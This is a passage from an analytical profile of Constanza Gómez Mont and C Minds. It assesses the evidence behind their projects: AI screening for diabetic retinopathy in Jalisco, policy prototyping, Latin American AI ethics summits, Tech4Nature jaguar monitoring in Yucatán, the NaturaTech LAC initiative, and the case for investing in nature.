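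C Minds had a more definite role in the programme's branch in Jalisco, the state around Guadalajara. Salud Digital reported that the Bank, the state government, the Tec de Monterrey university and C Minds started fAIr Jalisco, also called fAIr LAC Jalisco, in 2020 as a three-year project. Its best-documented pilot tested AI for detecting diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina and can cause blindness. fAIr LAC's *Diabetic retinopathy* cites an estimate that 16.4 million people in Mexico will have diabetes by 2030. Many live far from a specialist who could catch the damage early.

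The Inter-American Development Bank's *Implementation of artificial intelligence to improve diabetic retinopathy care* describes how health workers invited people at risk to one of three clinics and photographed their retinas. A deep-learning system, trained on examples to recognise signs of disease, made a preliminary diagnosis. Ophthalmologists from the state's professional college then checked the result, and patients who needed treatment got an appointment with a specialist. Diagnosis and referral took one to two days.

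The partners presented their results in August 2022. The clinics had examined more than 1,000 people with diabetes free of charge and made about 100 diagnoses, according to Jalisco TV. One of the developers told Tec de Monterrey that the system was "never going to replace a doctor", and a doctor reviewed its findings before any referral.

Researchers later tested a newer screening system, released through the same Jalisco government code account, on 1,046 local patients whose images had not been used to develop it. They compared it with EyeArt, a commercial product approved by the US regulator. The Jalisco system was 6–19% more accurate and 10–20% better on specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. It also performed about equally well across demographic groups, which partly answers Ramos's worry about medical technology. A system developed for Jalisco has an advantage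 on patients from Jalisco, but that is also a reason to build one locally.

These are good results for a small pilot, but they measure the screening, not how many people kept their sight, which would take years of follow-up. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, selected the project as a responsible AI initiative in 2020, according to IRCAI, a UNESCO-sponsored AI research centre. The selection came two years before the results, so it was based on the project's design, and it did not give Gómez Mont a post in the Partnership.

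There is less evidence about C Minds' own contribution. Every account lists it as one of the four partners, but none describes its work separately. Tec de Monterrey's researchers built the system and the clinics examined the patients. C Minds more likely helped with coordination and ethics, as it does elsewhere.

### Testing a rule before passing it

Gómez Mont's most distinctive proposal for AI regulation is the policy prototype, the kind of trial that C Minds ran in Uruguay. At the Internet Governance Forum she described prototypes under way in Mexico. A civil society group brought together regulators, companies, start-ups and outside experts and facilitated their work on a single question, such as what it would mean to regulate transparent and explainable AI.

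That is a sensible choice of subject, because explainability has broad support but is hard to define. A bank customer who is refused a loan wants a reason in plain language, while an auditor may need the model's data and test results. Xiang pointed out in the same session that revealing more about a system can help hackers attack it, and that strict but unclear rules are hardest on small companies, which have fewer people to work on compliance. A trial can reveal such problems while the rule is still easy to change.

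Companies that volunteer for a trial are probably more cooperative than those that most need restraining, so a prototype is better at showing whether a rule is workable than whether it will prevent abuse.

Gómez Mont said that prototypes make policy more effective and give participants a sense of ownership, but she offered no results from the Mexican trials. She did not identify the companies involved, the text they tested or any change a regulator made afterwards. C Minds likewise names the partners and subject of the Uruguayan project but does not show that the guidance changed a rule. The method is promising, but the case for it is still mostly theoretical.

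### Other posts and the Paris award

According to her World Economic Forum profile, Gómez Mont also co-founded the Latin America Circle of the Global Initiative on AI ethics run by the IEEE, the international association of engineers that writes many technical standards, and advised on regional coordination. The initiative is well established, and UNESCO's experts cited its work in their draft, but the profile is the only source for her part in it. Her confirmed connection with the OECD is limited to its citation of the 2020 brief she wrote with Zapata.

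The same profile mentions a Paris Peace Forum award for "one of the 10 most promising initiatives", which went to AI for Climate, a C Minds project. The Forum is a yearly meeting on international cooperation. In 2020 it received more than 850 applications and presented 100 projects, and a jury chose ten for a year of support, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Reviewing the third edition and announcing the Scale-up projects* (2020). The support included introductions to partners and help finding funds.

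C Minds won again in November 2024 with a project called AI for Climate and Biodiversity. By then the Paris Peace Forum was describing its support as non-financial. The Forum's announcement called a different project the first ever selected for a second year, so it must have treated the two C Minds entries as separate. The Forum's *AI for Climate and Biodiversity* lists Google and Microsoft among the funders of C Minds' AI work, so their partnerships with C Minds involved money.

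### What governments have done with the Recommendation

Latin American governments have actively taken up the Recommendation even though it is not legally binding. UNESCO offers them two main tools: the Readiness Assessment Methodology, for assessing how well prepared a country is, and the Ethical Impact Assessment, for assessing a particular AI system. A network of experts advises governments on both, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024). Mexico went through the readiness assessment, and UNESCO presented the findings in the Mexican Senate in July 2024 (UNESCO, 2024). Chile went further and introduced an AI bill and a national policy.

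The region's governments also coordinate through summits on AI ethics. Ministers and senior officials met in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024, which led to a working group and a first joint roadmap for 2024–2025. They met for the third time in Santo Domingo on 25–26 June 2026, with support from UNESCO and CAF, the development bank that had published Gómez Mont's brief. They approved a new roadmap there, which OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) summarizes.

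Its five themes are governance and regulation, talent and the future of work, protection of vulnerable groups, the environment and climate, and infrastructure. The governments plan to set up a regional group of specialists on AI and disinformation, write a guide to responding quickly to disinformation, and agree on a standard for data infrastructure. They also want an open online course on taking account of gender in AI work, close to what Gómez Mont asked for in 2021. The summary does not connect her with the summit.

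The ministers described the new roadmap as a move from planning to implementation, but most of the promised outputs are still groups, guides, courses and studies, which cost less than new regulators and are easier to finish. The working group is now permanent and will monitor progress. The summits are to become annual, although there was none between Montevideo in 2024 and Santo Domingo in 2026. Governments gave themselves 12 months to carry out the plan, so the first results are due by the middle of 2027.

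## Work on AI for climate and biodiversity

Gómez Mont turned towards the environment in about 2020, the year UNESCO appointed her. The Paris Peace Forum, which gave an award to the C Minds programme AI for Climate, dates the programme to 2020. *Harnessing the power of AI and community centered approaches to monitor Jaguars*, a July 2024 entry on Panorama, where conservation projects share their methods, mentions a four-year collaboration between AI for Climate and the Yucatán state government, which fits that date.

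Gómez Mont's stated reason for this work is the size of the problem. In an undated podcast, Global Arena Research Institute's *Possibilities of AI & Human Rights with Constanza Gomez Mont*, she called climate change "the biggest challenge we face as humanity". According to the episode notes, her organisation had moved over time from social to environmental work. There was probably also a practical reason, as Mexico's federal government had let its AI strategy lapse, while Yucatán's government was willing to work with C Minds.

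AI for Climate runs field projects and helps governments, mainly in Latin America, develop "twin transition" policies. The term usually means planning the digital and green transitions together. For example, a government attracting data centres would also plan clean power for them. Gómez Mont's World Economic Forum profile uses the phrase without defining it or naming a resulting policy, so the policy work is hard to assess, while the fieldwork is much better documented.

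### Counting jaguars in Yucatán

The main project is Tech4Nature Mexico, which began in 2022 in the Dzilam de Bravo State Reserve, an area of mangrove, savannah and low forest on Yucatán's coast. It is part of a global partnership between Huawei and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) that has supported 13 projects in 11 countries. C Minds leads the Mexican project with the state government, local communities, Huawei and the IUCN.

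Nearly half of Mexico's jaguars live on the Yucatán Peninsula, according to Panorama, and the species has lost more than 40% of its range in the country. Farming has pushed into its habitat, ranchers kill jaguars to protect cattle, and poachers hunt them for trade. To protect the animals, a state first has to know where they are, and sending people to search thousands of hectares of swamp and forest is expensive.

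The team began with 15 camera traps and 30 sound recorders. Local people helped choose the sites and now look after the equipment. One of them, Juan Castillo, grew up in a family that thought killing jaguars was a fair way to defend its herd. He later moved his cattle out of the reserve and now tends the cameras with a friend who used to hunt.

A camera takes pictures when an animal moves past its sensor. According to Huawei's project page, networked cameras send their images straight to the company's cloud service, and rangers collect images from the others once a month. Image-recognition software then finds the pictures that contain a jaguar, which saves someone from looking through thousands of photographs. It also identifies each jaguar by its unique pattern of spots.

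Data engineering students at the Polytechnic University of Yucatán spent a school year building the image models. Jaguars are rare, so the cameras captured few images to train on, and the team had to gather animal pictures from other sources. The students also knew little about jaguars and could have trained their own mistakes into the software, so a biologist who specialises in wild cats taught them and checked their work.

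Rainforest Connection, a conservation technology group, analyzed the sound recordings with software that compares them with known calls, and local experts confirmed which species were present. The recordings captured more species where there was more low-canopy forest.

Panorama gives the image system's precision as 93%. Precision normally means the share of a system's positive findings that are correct, so about seven in every hundred would be wrong. It does not measure how many jaguars the software missed. The entry also gives one figure for both spotting jaguars and telling them apart. Telling them apart is harder, and mistakes there matter more because a single wrong match can cause one animal to be counted as two.

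The jaguar count is the project's best-known result. In *From data to impact*, Cervera (2026), the project's coordinator at C Minds, reports three jaguars in the first year and 16 by the fourth. Huawei (2023) had announced at least five in May 2023: two males, a female and two cubs. The two accounts agree if Cervera left out the cubs. The total had reached seven by July 2024 and nine by April 2025, according to *Phase Two of Tech4Nature Jaguar Protection Project Launched in Mexico* (2025), a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP.

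The fivefold increase in the count almost certainly overstates any recovery in the population. The team has been watching for longer and with more equipment. It had 26 cameras and 60 recorders by May 2026, according to IUCN's *Tech4Nature Mexico recognised with GSMA GLOMO LATAM award for advancing jaguar conservation* (2026). More cameras find more jaguars even when the population stays the same. The figure may also be a running total that includes animals that have since died or left. In 2024 the sensors covered 4,000 hectares, about 6% of the reserve's original area, so the count of 16 does not cover the whole reserve. It does establish that a number of jaguars live there, and the cubs are good evidence that they breed there.

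The other totals have grown much less. The project had identified 146 species by July 2024 and just over 147 by May 2026. It reported more than 600,000 sound files on both dates, so either most of the recording took place in the first phase or nobody has updated the figure.

The state government is the most important user of the results. It enlarged the protected area from 69,000 to 104,000 hectares within the project's first two years, and it is revising the reserve's management plan with local communities. IUCN credits the project with contributing to the enlargement. That is reasonable, because a government seldom redraws a boundary over one dataset, but evidence of breeding jaguars helps an official who already wants to. If the enlargement would not have happened without the monitoring, the extra 35,000 hectares are the project's most important result.

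Two further claims need caution. IUCN's *Mexico celebrates one year of the Tech4Nature project in Dzilam de Bravo* mentions reports that illegal hunting had fallen, but it gives no numbers, and the authorities had also increased their presence in the reserve, which alone could explain a drop. Panorama and the Paris Peace Forum both write as if the reserve had already joined the IUCN Green List, which recognises protected areas that are well and fairly run. But Cervera was still listing progress towards the Green List among the priorities for 2026, so the reserve had probably only entered the process.

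The team has put its models and methods on GitHub for other conservationists to reuse, and has built an open platform, BioScanner, to combine data from different places. Cervera argues that conservation tools depend on the institutions around them, and that where those are weak, "no platform saves it". By that reasoning, the project faces the same risk as Mexico's AI strategy, since a new state government could lose interest. She also writes that the local monitoring needs continued investment to last.

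### NaturaTech LAC

Gómez Mont also directs NaturaTech LAC, a newer initiative that tries to do for a whole region what Tech4Nature does for one reserve. It is a joint initiative of C Minds and IDB Lab, the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank.

IDB Lab's *LAC Nature Tech Center* (2023), a summary written during the project's design, budgeted $2 million, half as a grant from IDB Lab and a quarter each from Climate Collective and a French fund that the Bank manages. The project then grew. EWS's *NaturaTech LAC*, an entry in a database that tracks development-bank projects for the communities they affect, records a board vote on 13 November 2023, an investment of $3 million and a total cost of $7.29 million. It doesn't explain who covers the difference, though a donor fund for the Amazon joined the backers before the launch. The money is a large sum for an organisation as small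 as C Minds, which receives it and carries out the project.

The plan has four parts: paying for prototypes, training people who work in conservation, bringing together groups that seldom meet, and recording what they learn. IDB Lab chose Panama, Honduras, Guatemala and the Dominican Republic as the first countries, with Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico as possible additions. The database entry now lists all seven.

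NaturaTech LAC began choosing technologies through an open competition, which IDB (2024) announced at the launch in June 2024. Entries were due by 15 August, and winners were to be named that October at COP16, the UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia. The competition sought pioneering technology that serves conservation, but the announcement includes no scoring criteria or prize amounts. IDB also promised an incubator for community projects and start-ups, a generative AI tool for nature-based solutions, and a course combining digital skills with traditional knowledge.

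By late 2025 NaturaTech LAC had also started a regional alliance on jaguar corridors, the strips of habitat that let animals move between populations. It had joined as a partner in an investment challenge and in Cali's biodiversity week, where it planned to launch Nature500, a platform for start-ups. These activities mostly bring people together, which was one of the project's four aims. The announcements don't include field results for any funded prototype.

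IDB Lab hoped that the technology would support biodiversity credits, units that a company buys to pay for a measured gain in nature. C Minds wants Indigenous communities to be able to sell them, with AI supplying the measurements. Communities that protect a forest have a strong claim to be paid for it. But as the jaguar count shows, a seller paid for every additional jaguar could earn money by adding cameras. A credit scheme would need to fix the survey method in advance and have someone without a stake in the sale check the count.

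### Her case for investing in nature

Gómez Mont has made her case at conferences and in print. In February 2024 she gave a short talk at the World AI Cannes Festival on using AI to speed up work on climate and biodiversity. That April she joined an online panel, ITIF's *Harnessing AI for Carbon Neutrality* (2024), with speakers from the UN Development Programme, the carbon-removal company Carbon Direct and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to ITIF's summary, which does not quote her, the panel's premise was that AI can cut emissions by smoothing traffic and improving factories and supply chains. It can also forecast electricity supply and demand, which helps a grid cope with wind and solar power. These uses are plausible, and several are already common, but a company that sells AI chips would also have a commercial reason to promote them.

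She makes her own argument most clearly in *Global Biodiversity Week in Colombia could move the dial on nature financing* (2025), a World Economic Forum article that is mostly about money and barely mentions AI. She writes that Latin America has 40% of the world's biodiversity, yet less than 1% of financing reaches the communities that protect it. More than half of the world economy, $44 trillion of output, depends on nature. She concludes that investing in nature "is not philanthropy" but a sensible use of capital, and that businesses that help nature could generate $10.1 trillion a year.

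The point about communities is the strongest, because people who live in a forest often decide whether it survives, and paying them is cheaper than restoring the forest later. The investment case is weaker. An investor can't tell from a projection for the whole economy whether a particular mangrove will return any money, and its benefits, such as storm protection, mostly go to people who never pay for them. Gómez Mont acknowledges that unpredictable returns, regulatory gaps and land disputes keep investors away. One of her own examples, a fund for African landscapes, combines commercial money with philanthropy, which suggests that commercial money was not enough.

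She also had a stake in the events she was praising. The article names NaturaTech LAC as a partner in both the Cali week and the investment challenge, so readers who knew she directed it could see the connection.

The week ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, according to Invest Pacific's *Semana de la Biodiversidad*, and included meetings of cities and an innovation summit. The organisers also launched the CEIBA Council, which is meant to steer money and policy towards biodiversity over the long term. The council can coordinate investors but can't settle who owns land, one of the obstacles Gómez Mont identified.

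### The cost of the computing

Critics of using AI for climate work point out that AI also harms the environment. *Rethinking AI in the age of climate collapse* (2026) weighs better forecasts and monitoring against the energy that data centres use and the resources that go into hardware. Inria Chile's *AI for Climate Action* (2025), from a research centre that itself promotes AI for climate science, also cites high water use and low recycling rates for components.

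Mexico will soon face this problem because its federal government is planning a large supercomputer, Cōātlīcue. Climate Scorecard's *Mexico: Climate Change and Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI will help the climate only if the country also invests heavily in renewable power and the grid.

The objection has little force against the jaguar project, because sorting 100,000 photographs and 600,000 sound files over four years is a small job compared with running a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people. It has more force against the general claim that AI is good for the climate, because a few conservation projects that use little computing can make a much larger build-out of data centres look greener than it is. Huawei, Google and Microsoft have all supported C Minds' work, and all three sell cloud computing, which gives them a reason to publicise the jaguar data but doesn't make the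 data wrong.

Neither the Cali article nor ITIF's summary of the April panel addresses the objection, but Gómez Mont helped draft the UNESCO Recommendation, which covers AI's environmental harms. Twin transition planning could also be a practical answer if it made new computing conditional on new clean power. AI for Climate would make a stronger case if it published its systems' energy use alongside the number of species they find.

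### Honours and current posts

Gómez Mont was one of 16 fellows in Yale's climate leadership programme in 2024 (Yale Emerging Climate Leaders Fellowship, 2024). The five-month, three-part course is for people working on climate and clean energy in the Global South, according to a call for the following year's applicants (Opportunities for Africans, 2024). The 2024 group met in New Haven, Brussels and Paris, and spoke with officials from the International Energy Agency and the European Commission. Some fellows started a podcast on nature-based solutions and a policy guide for cities facing extreme heat.

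Her profile on illuminem, a sustainability publisher, also calls her a UN Climate Change COP Impact Maker. illuminem's *Meet the 2025 Impact Makers transforming our world* (2025) reports that 50 people received the title that year and describes it as one of the UN climate body's highest awards. illuminem's chief executive was among the 50, so that description is hardly neutral. The entry for the Dzilam reserve lists the whole jaguar team's achievements, including partnerships in Costa Rica and Brazil.

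In May 2026, the project won a social impact award from the GSMA, the trade association for the mobile industry, to which Huawei is a major supplier. In March, it was featured at a UN conference in Brazil on migratory species, where governments agreed on a regional plan to protect jaguars and connect their habitats. Cervera spoke for C Minds when the award was announced and wrote that spring's progress report.

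Gómez Mont's most recent listed posts are founder and chief executive of C Minds, according to the World Economic Forum, and director of NaturaTech LAC, according to illuminem. Neither profile has a date.
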